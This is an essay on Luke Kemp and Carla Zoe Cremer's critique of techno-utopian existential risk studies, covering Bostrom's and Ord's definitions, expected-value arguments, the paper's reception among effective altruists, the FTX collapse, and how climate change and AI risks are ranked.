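# Luke Kemp's critique of techno-utopian existential risk studies

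## The approach that Kemp and Cremer criticised

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that studies human extinction and worldwide catastrophe. At the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who worked in the field, posted *Democratising Risk*, a 35-page critique of its foundations, online. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field had taken its definitions, and with them its priorities, from one unusual picture of a good future, in which humanity's descendants reach the limits of technology, settle space and exist in astronomical numbers, mostly as something other than *Homo sapiens*. They called this outlook the techno-utopian approach. They argued that few people share it, and that relying on it makes for poor risk analysis and could justify dangerous measures.

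### Two authors inside the field

Kemp came to the subject from climate diplomacy. He has a doctorate in international relations from the Australian National University, where he also lectured on environmental policy. In *Meet the Researcher* (2020), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he recalled that a lecture on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, became his "gateway drug to existential risk". The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012.

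Kemp was on CSER's staff when he wrote the critique, but his tie to it seems to have been looser since. He was a research associate there in 2020 and gave CSER as his affiliation on the 2021 paper. By December 2023 he had a fellowship at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, and *EHUM Talk* (2023), a lecture notice from NDIAS, the university's institute for advanced study, listed him as a "research affiliate" of CSER. Penguin Random House's *Goliath's Curse*, the publisher's page for his 2025 book on collapse, also lists him as a research affiliate. A Cambridge directory entry, CSaP's *Dr Luke Kemp*, still lists him as a research associate, probably because nobody has updated it.

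Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. The *FHI Final Report* has chapters on AI risk, digital minds and the ethics of human enhancement, so Cremer was criticising ideas close to the centre of the institute's work. Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped to start it. By Cremer and Kemp's count in December 2021, the movement's main foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given FHI over $14 million and spent $196 million on potential risks from AI.

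Kemp worked in the field but was never much of a believer in its founding texts. In the 2020 interview he recommended Ord's *The Precipice* and two other books to newcomers, but told them to read all three with "a pinch of salt". He also said the field still had to improve its definition of existential risk, among other things.

### The case for counting lost potential

The approach has a stronger case than its critics' label, "techno-utopian", suggests. People manage most dangers by trial and error, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, pointed out that they cannot learn from extinction this way. Protection against extinction is also a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and the harm is multiplied if future generations are counted. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically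 curtail its potential". By that standard, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Critics often quote that line, which comes directly after he acknowledges that such events are tragic for the people they affect. He also warned that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom reworded the definition to cover premature extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced his four classes of catastrophe with new ones defined in terms of "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

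| Class in 2002 | What happens | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Extinction before technological maturity |
| Crunches | Human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity" | Failure to reach maturity, through collapse or a permanent plateau |
| Shrieks | Some posthumanity arises, in a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Maturity in an irredeemably flawed form |
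| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Ruin after maturity, with the potential still unfulfilled |

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, and without the posthuman vocabulary, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave two examples that don't involve extinction: a ruined world whose survivors can only ever be foragers, and a "world in chains" under a permanent totalitarian regime. His moral premise is that "the people still to come don't count any less than we do". MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) starts from the same premise and adds that there could be a great many future people and that present choices can make their lives better or worse.

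None of this depends on humanity settling other galaxies. It is also not unusual to want a definition that covers more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions and finds an extinction-only one too narrow because it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad probably want a term that covers such a dictatorship.

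### Bostrom's sum

The passage that critics cite most often is an expected-value calculation from the 2013 article. Expected value is the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ was the number of subjective years that simulated human minds could live through if future civilisations turned matter into computers. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10⁵² lives, which is the number his calculation starts from. Cremer and Kemp give the 10⁵⁴ as a number of people, and report Bostrom as supposing a 1% chance of it.

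- A 1% chance that the estimate is right leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
- Bostrom then imagines cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
- Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's stated answer, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10²⁰, which does not follow from his premises. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this in *Help me understand this expected value calculation* and concluded that he had understated the result by a factor of ten billion, which would make the correct figure 10³⁰. One of them wondered whether he meant the old British billion, a million million, but then the calculation gives 10²⁴ and his stated answer becomes 10²⁶. With the ordinary billion, starting from 10⁵⁴ people, as Cremer and Kemp do, would give 10³². The error does not weaken Bostrom's argument,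 because the correct product is larger than the one he printed.

The same article has a more conservative version of the calculation, which is arithmetically correct and counts only biological humans on Earth. A billion people at a time for a billion years comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10⁸ (a hundred million) expected lives.

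Both versions depend on the danger passing. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to survive about five more, compared with the ten million centuries in Bostrom's billion years. A defender can correctly answer that even a small chance of lasting safety makes the expected value huge again, but the conclusion then depends once more on multiplying a small probability by an enormous value.

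Cremer and Kemp (2024) compare this pattern to "Pascal's mugging" in *Democratising Risk*, the revised text of the paper. In this thought experiment, a stranger claiming to be a wizard offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet, and the expected value favours handing it over, however unlikely the story. Defenders of the approach usually reply that the chance of disaster from AI is nowhere near that small. Cremer and Kemp think this avoids the question, because it gives no rule for risks that really are remote. They suggest a plausibility threshold below which the field should not work on a risk. They also object that numbers make private guesses look objective. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) had already complained of "a false sense of statistical precision" in the same calculation.

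### Three pillars and an "ideal type"

Cremer and Kemp trace the approach to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond present human biology, and the approach takes from it the expectation of longer, happier and far more numerous lives. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. Strong longtermism is the view that in many important choices the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. The combination is more demanding than any one of the beliefs. A transhumanist need not think that anyone has a duty to create more people, and a total utilitarian who expected humanity to die out soon would have little reason to look beyond the present century.

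Kemp and Cremer's most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 classes, this is a permanent plateau and so an existential catastrophe, the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Anyone who simply adds up well-being must also consider the two outcomes almost equally bad on Bostrom's figures, which the shared category alone would not imply. The peaceful billion years would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, or 10⁻³⁶ of the 10⁵² he thinks possible.

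Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", an abstraction that real texts and thinkers match to varying degrees, much as one can speak of capitalism although every capitalist country differs. The caveat is fair, but it makes their claim that the approach dominates the field hard to test, and an obvious objection is that no such dominant approach exists.

There is good evidence that definitions based on lost potential dominated the field, but Cremer and Kemp assert, and do not show, that most of its researchers held all three beliefs. They counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 articles in May 2021, against 24 for a 2018 article that offered an alternative framework. The 2018 article had had much less time to collect citations, though, and researchers can cite a definition without sharing its author's hopes. Greaves, who has no stake in their critique, agrees that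 most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by lost potential and that Bostrom's wording is probably the most cited. However, CSER's home page in January 2022 described the centre's subject as risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse" and did not mention potential. Ord is an imperfect fit too. His *Existential risk* (2020), a chapter of *The Precipice*, also appeals to what people owe the past and to the virtues of a civilisation, and Los Angeles Review of Books' *In Optimism Lies Urgency* quotes his advice to colleagues, "Don't be fanatical".

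Cremer and Kemp answer Ord's wider appeal by arguing that duties to the past, or to the next few generations, explain why someone should care about extinction but do not lead to strong longtermism. They also find little reassurance in the usual advice for people unsure of their ethics, which is to weigh several moral theories by how likely each is to be true. Once the calculation includes a vast future population, total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the other theories even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

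### Potential before reflection

Ord's definition was meant to avoid all this by leaving "potential" open. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* sets out his strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which the risks are low and stay low. It begins the "Long Reflection", an unhurried collective discussion of what the best kind of future would be, only after that.

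Cremer and Kemp consider this approach circular. It defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, which humanity is supposed to work out during the Long Reflection. But the Long Reflection cannot start until humanity has dealt with the existential risks. Without some prior idea of that potential, nobody could tell which risks to reduce or when humanity was secure.

They then concede much of the reply. Some futures, such as a nuclear winter, would appeal to almost no one, and an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction is worth avoiding, even if they disagree about why. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born.

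Maheshwari explains in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* that Ord uses "potential" to mean the whole set of futures still open to humanity. Humanity can keep its options open before it has ranked them, just as a family can protect its savings before it has decided what to buy. Ord thinks people could at least work out how much certainty or consensus would be enough at the end, and he does not ask for unanimity.

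The reply works for extinction but is less successful for other catastrophes, and Greaves gives the best example. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. Every good future is still possible, since the regime might fall, so the set of open futures has not shrunk. Calling the takeover a catastrophe means saying that much better futures have become unlikely and much worse ones likely, which requires ranking them. A notion of potential therefore has to give up neutrality to include Ord's own "world in chains". This circularity hardly matters for a world dictatorship, because almost every moral view ranks it near the bottom. It matters a good deal for a permanent return to foraging, or for the quiet billion years on Earth, where reasonable people would rank the outcomes differently.

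The other four objections also concern Ord's attempt to leave human potential undefined. Cremer and Kemp note that he gives it techno-utopian content anyway. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on space settlement, and he counts a permanent loss of agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why a life without farming must fall short of human potential. They doubt that anyone can reduce risk while staying neutral between values, given how bitterly people disagreed over COVID-19, a much smaller crisis. They also prefer Bostrom's open transhumanism to Ord's apparent neutrality, because readers can allow for a commitment they can see.

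Their last objection is that the definition is too vague for replicable risk assessment, because it leaves open how much potential must be lost and how sure one must be that the loss is permanent. People in effective altruism had been raising these questions too. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) includes the amount of potential that must be destroyed in its list of the concept's unsettled points. Greaves later gave more exact candidate definitions. In one of them, an existential catastrophe occurs when the expected value of the future falls by more than a fraction α of the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The definition is precise except for α, which is only "a large fraction", so two analysts could apply it correctly and still disagree about a given event.

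### How rare are these values?

Cremer and Kemp believe that the techno-utopian vision is a fringe position in the world. The claim is plausible, but their figures support it less well than one would expect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of that group. But the same survey put deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, at about 26% and virtue ethics at about 18%, so every theory is a minority view among philosophers. Philosophers are also a poor sample of humanity.

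Their other figure comes from a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey is decent evidence about who joined the association, but not about how many people outside it would accept some transhumanist ideas, which Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows.

Studies of the general public are more useful, though their results are mixed. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not see it as uniquely bad. When told that survivors would build a very good future, most did see extinction as uniquely bad. In later studies in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found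 that people want far more resources spent on preventing extinction, but think it would have to be around 30% likely before preventing it became the highest priority. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. The public thus seems to agree with Bostrom and Ord that the field's subject is important, but to reject the overriding priority that Bostrom's calculation implies. Neither team asked a representative sample of the world's population what they want from the far future, which is the survey Cremer and Kemp would most like to see.

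Kemp and Cremer acknowledge that an uncommon view can be true. They argue that relying on a single uncommon view is dangerous when the whole species bears the consequences, and this argument underlies their case for democratic control later in the paper. Ord made a different point about democracy when he told Fitch that most of the people affected by today's decisions cannot vote, because they are children or do not exist yet. He proposed official representatives for them. Even a well-designed poll of living people would leave out those who do not exist yet.

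### Separating the ethics from the science

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field's subject into four. "Extinction ethics" would cover how bad human extinction is, and why. "Existential ethics" would compare different forms of society to determine what, if anything, counts as humanity's potential. The study of catastrophic risks would cover what makes global catastrophes more likely, and the study of extinction risks would do the same for extinction. The first two are mainly philosophy and the last two mainly science. The 2021 text described existential ethics largely as a comparison of possible futures, and the revised version adds the question of how societies should be organised now.

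The split would make risk estimates clearer. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction, but it also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. A separate extinction estimate would mean the same thing to a transhumanist and to someone who hopes humanity will live quietly on Earth for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the split could not be complete, since risk analysis always involves some value judgement, and deciding whether a safety measure is proportionate takes ethics as well as science.

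The two sides are closer on this idea than the tone of their dispute suggests. Greaves would keep a value-laden concept of existential catastrophe but use it to motivate separate, less value-laden analyses of the events that seem most likely to qualify, such as AI-driven lock-in. Such analyses would also fill a gap in the four-part scheme. A bloodless and permanent world dictatorship is not extinction, and it kills too few people to be a global catastrophe in the usual sense, which requires roughly a tenth of humanity to die. Under Cremer and Kemp's division, philosophers would discuss how bad it was, but no branch of the science would be responsible for estimating how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp do suggest that existential ethics begin by listing the dystopias that most moral views would reject. Risk analysts could close the gap by studying the causes and probability of each dystopia on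 that list, without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is.

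## How effective altruists received the paper

Much of the debate about *Democratising Risk* concerned how other effective altruists had treated its authors. Cremer announced the paper in December 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post she wrote for them both. The paper was then in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had picked because they expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that the two of them had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. Many reviewers had argued with the paper on its merits and improved it, but others had accused Cremer and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions.

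Her most serious allegation was that people who had told the authors their critique was invalid then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely for fear of offending funders. She wrote that these people, often senior scholars in the field, had argued that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that no dominant techno-utopian approach existed.

### What outsiders can check

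The post, the comments under it and the finished paper are public, but the attempts to stop publication took place in private, and Cremer has not named the people involved. Posting on the forum as CarlaZoeC, she later explained that she wanted the debate to be about incentives and structures, not individuals. That is a decent reason, but it leaves readers with little evidence of the attempts beyond her own account.

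One commenter asked what trying to prevent publication had involved. A year later, Cremer (2023) gave more detail in a Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She recalled that some effective altruists had urged the authors not to publish, because the paper might cost the movement vital donations and the authors' own institutions might not survive. This was pressure, which can be heavy when it comes from senior people, but the authors could still publish. She also quoted private messages from people who agreed with her but were afraid to say so, one of whom admitted being "too cowardly" to post publicly.

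Carla Zoe Cremer, Kemp's co-author, claimed that identifying with effective altruism best predicted a hostile review. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because she and Kemp had deliberately recruited sceptics, and effective altruists were obvious candidates for a paper that attacks their movement's ideas. Some of the correlation probably came from how the reviewers were chosen.

People who controlled funding responded quickly. MacAskill, who had only skimmed the paper, wrote that it pained him to hear of the pressure, and offered to help fund "red team" work, deliberate attempts to find fault with the movement's ideas. A grant-maker addressed as Nick said that such criticism would not count as a "black mark" in his funding decisions. Someone replying for Open Philanthropy added that whoever had warned the authors about funders had not spoken for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, which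 makes grants within the movement, was also interested in funding critiques.

These replies are reassuring about the funders, but they don't settle whether there was a chilling effect. Cremer's allegation was mainly about people lower down, who had some influence over jobs and grants and acted on what they thought the funders wanted. Even if these people were wrong about the funders, they could still have frightened a junior researcher into silence. The replies also came after publication, when punishing the authors would have looked terrible. And a chilling effect is hard to measure because it mostly stops papers from being written.

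There is some evidence against actual retaliation. Cremer and Kemp said from the start that they did not know whether the fears were warranted. In January 2023, more than a year after the paper came out, the Future of Humanity Institute was still funding Cremer's doctorate. She had earlier written on the forum that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication. This suggests that publishing did not end her career in the field, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened to someone without her standing or with a worse paper.

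A commenter called Rubi, whose account now appears under the name Rubi J. Hudson, argued that funders should eventually withdraw money from people who consistently make bad arguments. Rubi said that this was a general point and that *Democratising Risk* was nowhere near bad enough to qualify. Cremer found it hard not to read the argument as an insinuation. Other commenters objected that funders cannot easily tell bad work from work they disagree with.

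A side discussion in the same thread shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a funder has considered and rejected an idea or never considered it. One commenter complained that effective altruists had for years dismissed Michael Plant's argument that they neglected mental health. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he himself had looked into interventions to improve subjective well-being in 2015 and found the evidence poor. Plant then joined the discussion and described years of vague and shifting objections from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

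### Too broad and too quick

Rubi's main complaint was that the paper took on too much at once. Rubi argued that in several places it asserted that there was a case against the techno-utopian approach, with a citation or two, without making that case. Rubi also thought it passed over obvious counterarguments, including the case for slowing some technologies while speeding up others and the difficulty of giving future generations a say in a democracy. John Halstead, who later wrote a long report on climate change, agreed that the paper was too wide-ranging to engage with properly.

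Cremer replied that the paper had to be broad because the problems were connected, and a paper on only one of them would not have critiqued the whole approach. She wanted people to read it as something like a research agenda. The authors took clear positions on a few matters, such as the need for a more diverse field and more democratic policy-making, and otherwise listed questions the field had not answered. She also thought they faced a standard of proof that nobody applied to the texts they criticised.

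She has a point about the double standard, but Rubi's rejoinder is hard to answer. Pointing to unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions is a way of arguing against something, and it works only if the questions really are unanswered. Rubi had asked the authors to address only some of the most obvious counterarguments. Even a research agenda that leaves a debate open should mention it, so that newcomers know it exists.

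Cremer noted that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER had made a similar criticism. She said he had called the paper polemical and had advised the authors both to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives, advice she considered contradictory. Ó hÉigeartaigh commented in the thread only because another commenter had hinted that he might be Rubi. He denied it and added that he was on leave and had not read the current paper, which he imagined was much better than the draft he had seen. His criticism, known only from Cremer's account, was of that draft.

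Two other objections were more fundamental. Halstead thought Cremer and Kemp were unfair about expected value. He argued that Bostrom and others sympathetic to the approach had been among the first to write about Pascal's mugging, and that the alternatives have serious problems of their own. For example, if people should ignore very small probabilities, it is hard to see why they should vote, since in most US states one vote has less than a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. This is a good objection to a threshold based on probability alone. It is weaker against the *plausibility* threshold that Cremer and Kemp suggested, because past elections give a fairly solid basis for estimating the effect of a vote, and nothing comparable exists for estimating the population of a galactic civilisation.

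The other came from Adam Gleave, who made grant recommendations. He found the paper useful but doubted that the techno-utopian values mattered as much as the authors believed. Suppose someone wants only that eight billion ordinary humans keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives future people 1% of the weight of present ones. Gleave argued that, for many practical purposes, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

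The arithmetic mostly supports him. At 80 years per life, such a future contains about 10¹³ lives, which count for 10¹¹ after the discount, or roughly twelve times the present population. That is enough to justify work on any substantial risk of extinction, but it does not justify everything that Bostrom's numbers do. For example, the 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk that Bostrom imagines would be worth a billionth of one life. The values therefore matter little for large risks and a great deal for remote ones, so the size of the risks matters more to the dispute than Cremer and Kemp's emphasis on values suggests.

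Gleave was also unsure what it would mean to "democratise" research on existential risk. He thought most researchers would welcome colleagues from other disciplines, and he assumed that the authors did not want random citizens' juries to do the research themselves. He often could not tell whether the authors disagreed with the field or only with its emphasis.

### Bostrom's conditional case for surveillance

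The sharpest dispute over a single passage concerned Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that technological development might at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, for instance by giving small groups the means of mass destruction. Bostrom does not claim to know that this is true, but argues that if it is, extreme policing and surveillance, together with effective global governance, would be among the few ways to prevent that devastation.

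Cremer and Kemp wrote that the hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". Several commenters called this uncharitable. One pointed out that Bostrom also warns that despots could use such systems to put down rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. This commenter suggested that it would have been fair to report Bostrom's caveats and then argue that he takes the dangers too lightly.

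Cremer replied that what mattered was who would read the idea and how they would take it, not whether Bostrom was speculating. He had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top of the article. He had also written a popular version for the magazine Aeon, which ends by advising people with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes. She added that "turnkey totalitarianism" had been the centrepiece of his TED appearance and his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris.

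Her reply is a reasonable argument about Bostrom's responsibility for his audience, but it does not make the sentence in the paper accurate. Another commenter made her case better, arguing that a text must be either speculative philosophy, with the freedom that allows, or guidance for policy. If it is guidance for policy, the commenter said, a few sentences on the risks of total surveillance are not enough, and the author should deal with the actual history of police states.

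The expected-value reasoning that Cremer and Kemp criticise elsewhere also gives a reason to worry about the conditional itself. Someone who reasons that way doesn't have to believe the hypothesis to act on it, because a credence of a few per cent, multiplied by the loss of an enormous future, could seem to justify drastic precautions. But the danger of a permanent world tyranny belongs in the same calculation and could reverse the result.

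### Torres and the early draft

Some time after the post, a commenter reported that Émile P. Torres, by then among the harshest public critics of longtermism, had claimed on Twitter to have co-authored a "penultimate" version of the paper. The commenter called it extremely deceptive not to have disclosed this, and added that the forum had already banned Torres when the paper was written, which might explain some of the hostility Cremer had described. Cremer had written in a question-and-answer comment that she and Kemp were both longtermists, and another reader thought this misleading if a third author had regarded longtermism as dangerous.

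Cremer gave a different account. She wrote that Torres and Kemp invited her in December 2020 to join them on a very early draft. She liked some of its arguments but thought the content and tone needed major rewriting. She and Kemp parted ways with Torres because they wanted to take the paper in another direction, Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book, and the collaboration looked likely to be difficult. With Torres's agreement, she and Kemp cut the sections Torres had supplied and cited the book where they drew on it. Cremer added that the people whose reactions she had described in the post did not know about the early draft.

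She admitted that reception was one factor. Many effective altruists had come to discount anything with Torres's name on it, and she did not want them to dismiss the arguments for that reason.

"Penultimate" and "very early" cannot both be right, and only the drafts would show how much of Torres's work survived. If Cremer's chronology is correct, Torres's involvement cannot explain the reactions Cremer complained of, because those reviewers did not know about it. The complaint about disclosure does not depend on this chronology. A line in the acknowledgements would have met that complaint, but it would also have exposed the paper to the prejudice Cremer was trying to avoid.

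### The reforms and the collapse of FTX

In response to the funders' offers, Cremer drafted *EA Structural Reforms*, with comments from Kemp, and circulated it among funders before it became public. The public version dates from 12 November 2022, according to the reading list for the podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* Cremer sorted her proposals into those she was fairly sure of and those that needed more research.

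The more confident list included protection for whistleblowers in the movement's organisations, public lists of each institution's funders and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grant-making. Within five years, each institution was to halve its reliance on money from effective altruists, so that it would have to convince outsiders of its worth. Over the same period, funding decisions were to become collective, starting with small pots of money in a "safe" cause area. Participants would weigh arguments in public and then vote, and subject experts would always be involved. Meanwhile, a random sample of effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing committee. The more tentative list included a foundation to investigate and criticise the movement, and a rule that directors should not make strategic, funding and hiring decisions.

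In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for such measures. She then emailed him about testing decentralised grant-making and offered to advise whoever ran the project. MacAskill said he was busy and would pass it to his team, and by her account she never heard back.

That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022) reported that his money had "dried up forever". Cremer had met him in 2018, when she was a biology undergraduate and senior effective altruists encouraged her to interview at his trading firm. She wrote that MacAskill said on Twitter after the collapse that he had been wrong to give institutional safeguards a low priority.

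In the Vox article, Cremer blamed the disaster on a movement that relied on individuals' good intentions and had no institutions to catch their mistakes, rather than on longtermism or utilitarianism. She argued that whistleblowing incentives and democratic control of grants would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried.

Jan Kulveit disagreed in Griffes's *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), a forum thread about the article. He argued that professional investors such as Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek had billions at stake and missed the problems at FTX, so it was odd to expect its grantees to do better. Milan Griffes replied that those investors had been rushing to close deals in a hot market, while leading effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit answered that this might apply to the people close to FTX but not to the ordinary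 effective altruists whom Cremer had described.

Kulveit is probably right about detecting the fraud, but an organisation with several sources of income can survive fraud it failed to detect. Cremer's most relevant proposal was therefore to halve reliance on the movement's own donors. But it had a five-year deadline, and the collapse came nine months after her meeting with MacAskill, so even a prompt and enthusiastic response would have come mostly too late. Cremer said that asking only whether her reforms would have prevented this one disaster missed the point, because they were meant to lower risk in general.

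The complaint about fear came up again on 17 January 2023 in *Doing EA Better*, a very long critique by a group of effective altruists who stayed anonymous to protect their careers and their chances of funding. Their anonymity shows that they were sincerely afraid, but not that their fear was justified. They thought many readers probably agreed with them but had not said so in public, and they gave *Democratising Risk* and their own post as examples of work that the climate had discouraged. Both critiques were still published and widely read, which also counts against their claim.

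Some opponents of collective funding had reasons other than protecting their own power. One objection on the forum was that voters and committees would rarely back long shots or causes that almost everyone else neglects, which effective altruists want much of their money to support. Cremer's plan for small trials was a sensible way to test this. The closest thing to a trial seems to have been at FTX, whose philanthropic arm let other people hand out some of its grants. Cremer welcomed this, but as far as she knew, nobody had collected data on how well it worked.

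In January 2023 she wrote that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting any of her suggestions adopted. The movement had held an essay competition for criticism of itself, but she did not count this as reform. It is unclear how many of her suggestions any organisation had adopted by the end of 2026. A revised version of the paper was published as a book chapter in 2024.

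## Climate change, AI and the ranking of risks

If Gleave was right that people with quite different values would make similar decisions about large risks, it matters a lot how researchers work out which risks are large. Cremer and Kemp thought the field did this badly. By their account, researchers take a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. They count a hazard as an existential risk if it could do so directly, and give less attention to what Ord calls "risk factors", which could only make such a disaster more likely.

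They argued that this method favours the hazards people know least about. Scientists can estimate what warming does to harvests and health, and the estimates don't add up to extinction. Nobody can do the same for a future AI, so a writer can imagine how it might kill everyone without data to rule that out. They wrote that a field looking for one hazard to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". This can greatly affect how risks are ranked. Ord gave climate change about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He gave AI about one in ten, while conceding that the case for AI risk was the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

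Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask how much a process adds to the total risk of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes. They take their method from climate and disaster research, which divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A heatwave is a hazard, and the people living under it are exposed. They are more vulnerable if the power has failed. The response can also add to the risk, as when a government bans food exports after a bad harvest and spreads hunger to countries the heat never reached.

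### A volcano and a sunshade

Solar geoengineering is their best example. Aircraft would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the operators would have to keep replacing them. If a volcanic eruption stopped the flights for a long time, the remaining carbon dioxide would quickly cause the warming that the particles had prevented. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

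Assessing each hazard separately would miss the danger, because the eruption is too small to threaten humanity and the particles do little direct harm. But the sudden warming would expose every farming region at once. People's vulnerability would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting and whether anyone else could take over the flights. Responses affect the risk at two stages, since geoengineering is itself a response to climate change and governments would then have to respond to its failure.

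The example has limits. A big eruption also puts reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would give a country with spare aircraft some time to restart the programme. A long interruption probably requires a disaster that has already wrecked much of the world's industry, so nuclear war, which Cremer and Kemp also mention, is a more convincing trigger than a volcano. The example also depends on a kind of programme that no government yet runs at scale. Cremer and Kemp accept that some speculation is unavoidable and want methods that need less of it.

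### Why thin evidence may not lower a risk

Defenders of the usual ranking point out that people can recover from most disasters but not from extinction. They can add that the quality of the data on a hazard is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because humanity has survived every hazard with a long record. A field that set its priorities by the data would therefore tend to focus on survivable disasters. A lack of evidence makes a hazard's probability uncertain but not necessarily low.

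Kemp relies on the same principle when he writes about the climate. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that large uncertainties about dangerous surprises are "reasons to prioritize rather than neglect them". He could fairly answer that no science limits speculation about AI the way climate physics limits speculation about warming. But that is a difference of degree, and it changes as people build and test more AI systems.

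Halstead has two further arguments for ranking AI, pandemics and nuclear war above climate change. The first is that the ranking is about where the next dollar should go, and he estimated that philanthropists spend around $10 billion a year on climate and far less on the other risks. The second is that every hazard has indirect effects, and the hazards that do the most direct damage will usually do the most indirect damage too. This second argument is a real problem for Cremer and Kemp, because their richer method might raise the estimate for every risk without changing the order. To move climate change up the list, they would have to show that its indirect effects are unusually large.

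### *Climate Endgame*

Kemp's main attempt to start that work was an article published in August 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). He and ten co-authors, including the Earth-system scientists Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, Will Steffen and Timothy Lenton, asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction, and called the question "dangerously underexplored". The article is a perspective that sets out a research agenda, and it does not estimate the probability of extinction.

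The authors set aside the usual definition of existential risk because it requires society to settle its long-term values first, and they offered their own working definitions.

| Term | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3°C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
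| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% |
| Societal collapse | States fragment or fail, with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and of the society's identity |
| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction |

They chose 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. They admitted that these thresholds are partly arbitrary and that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. The last definition can therefore be criticized as vague, as Cremer and Kemp had criticized definitions based on lost potential.

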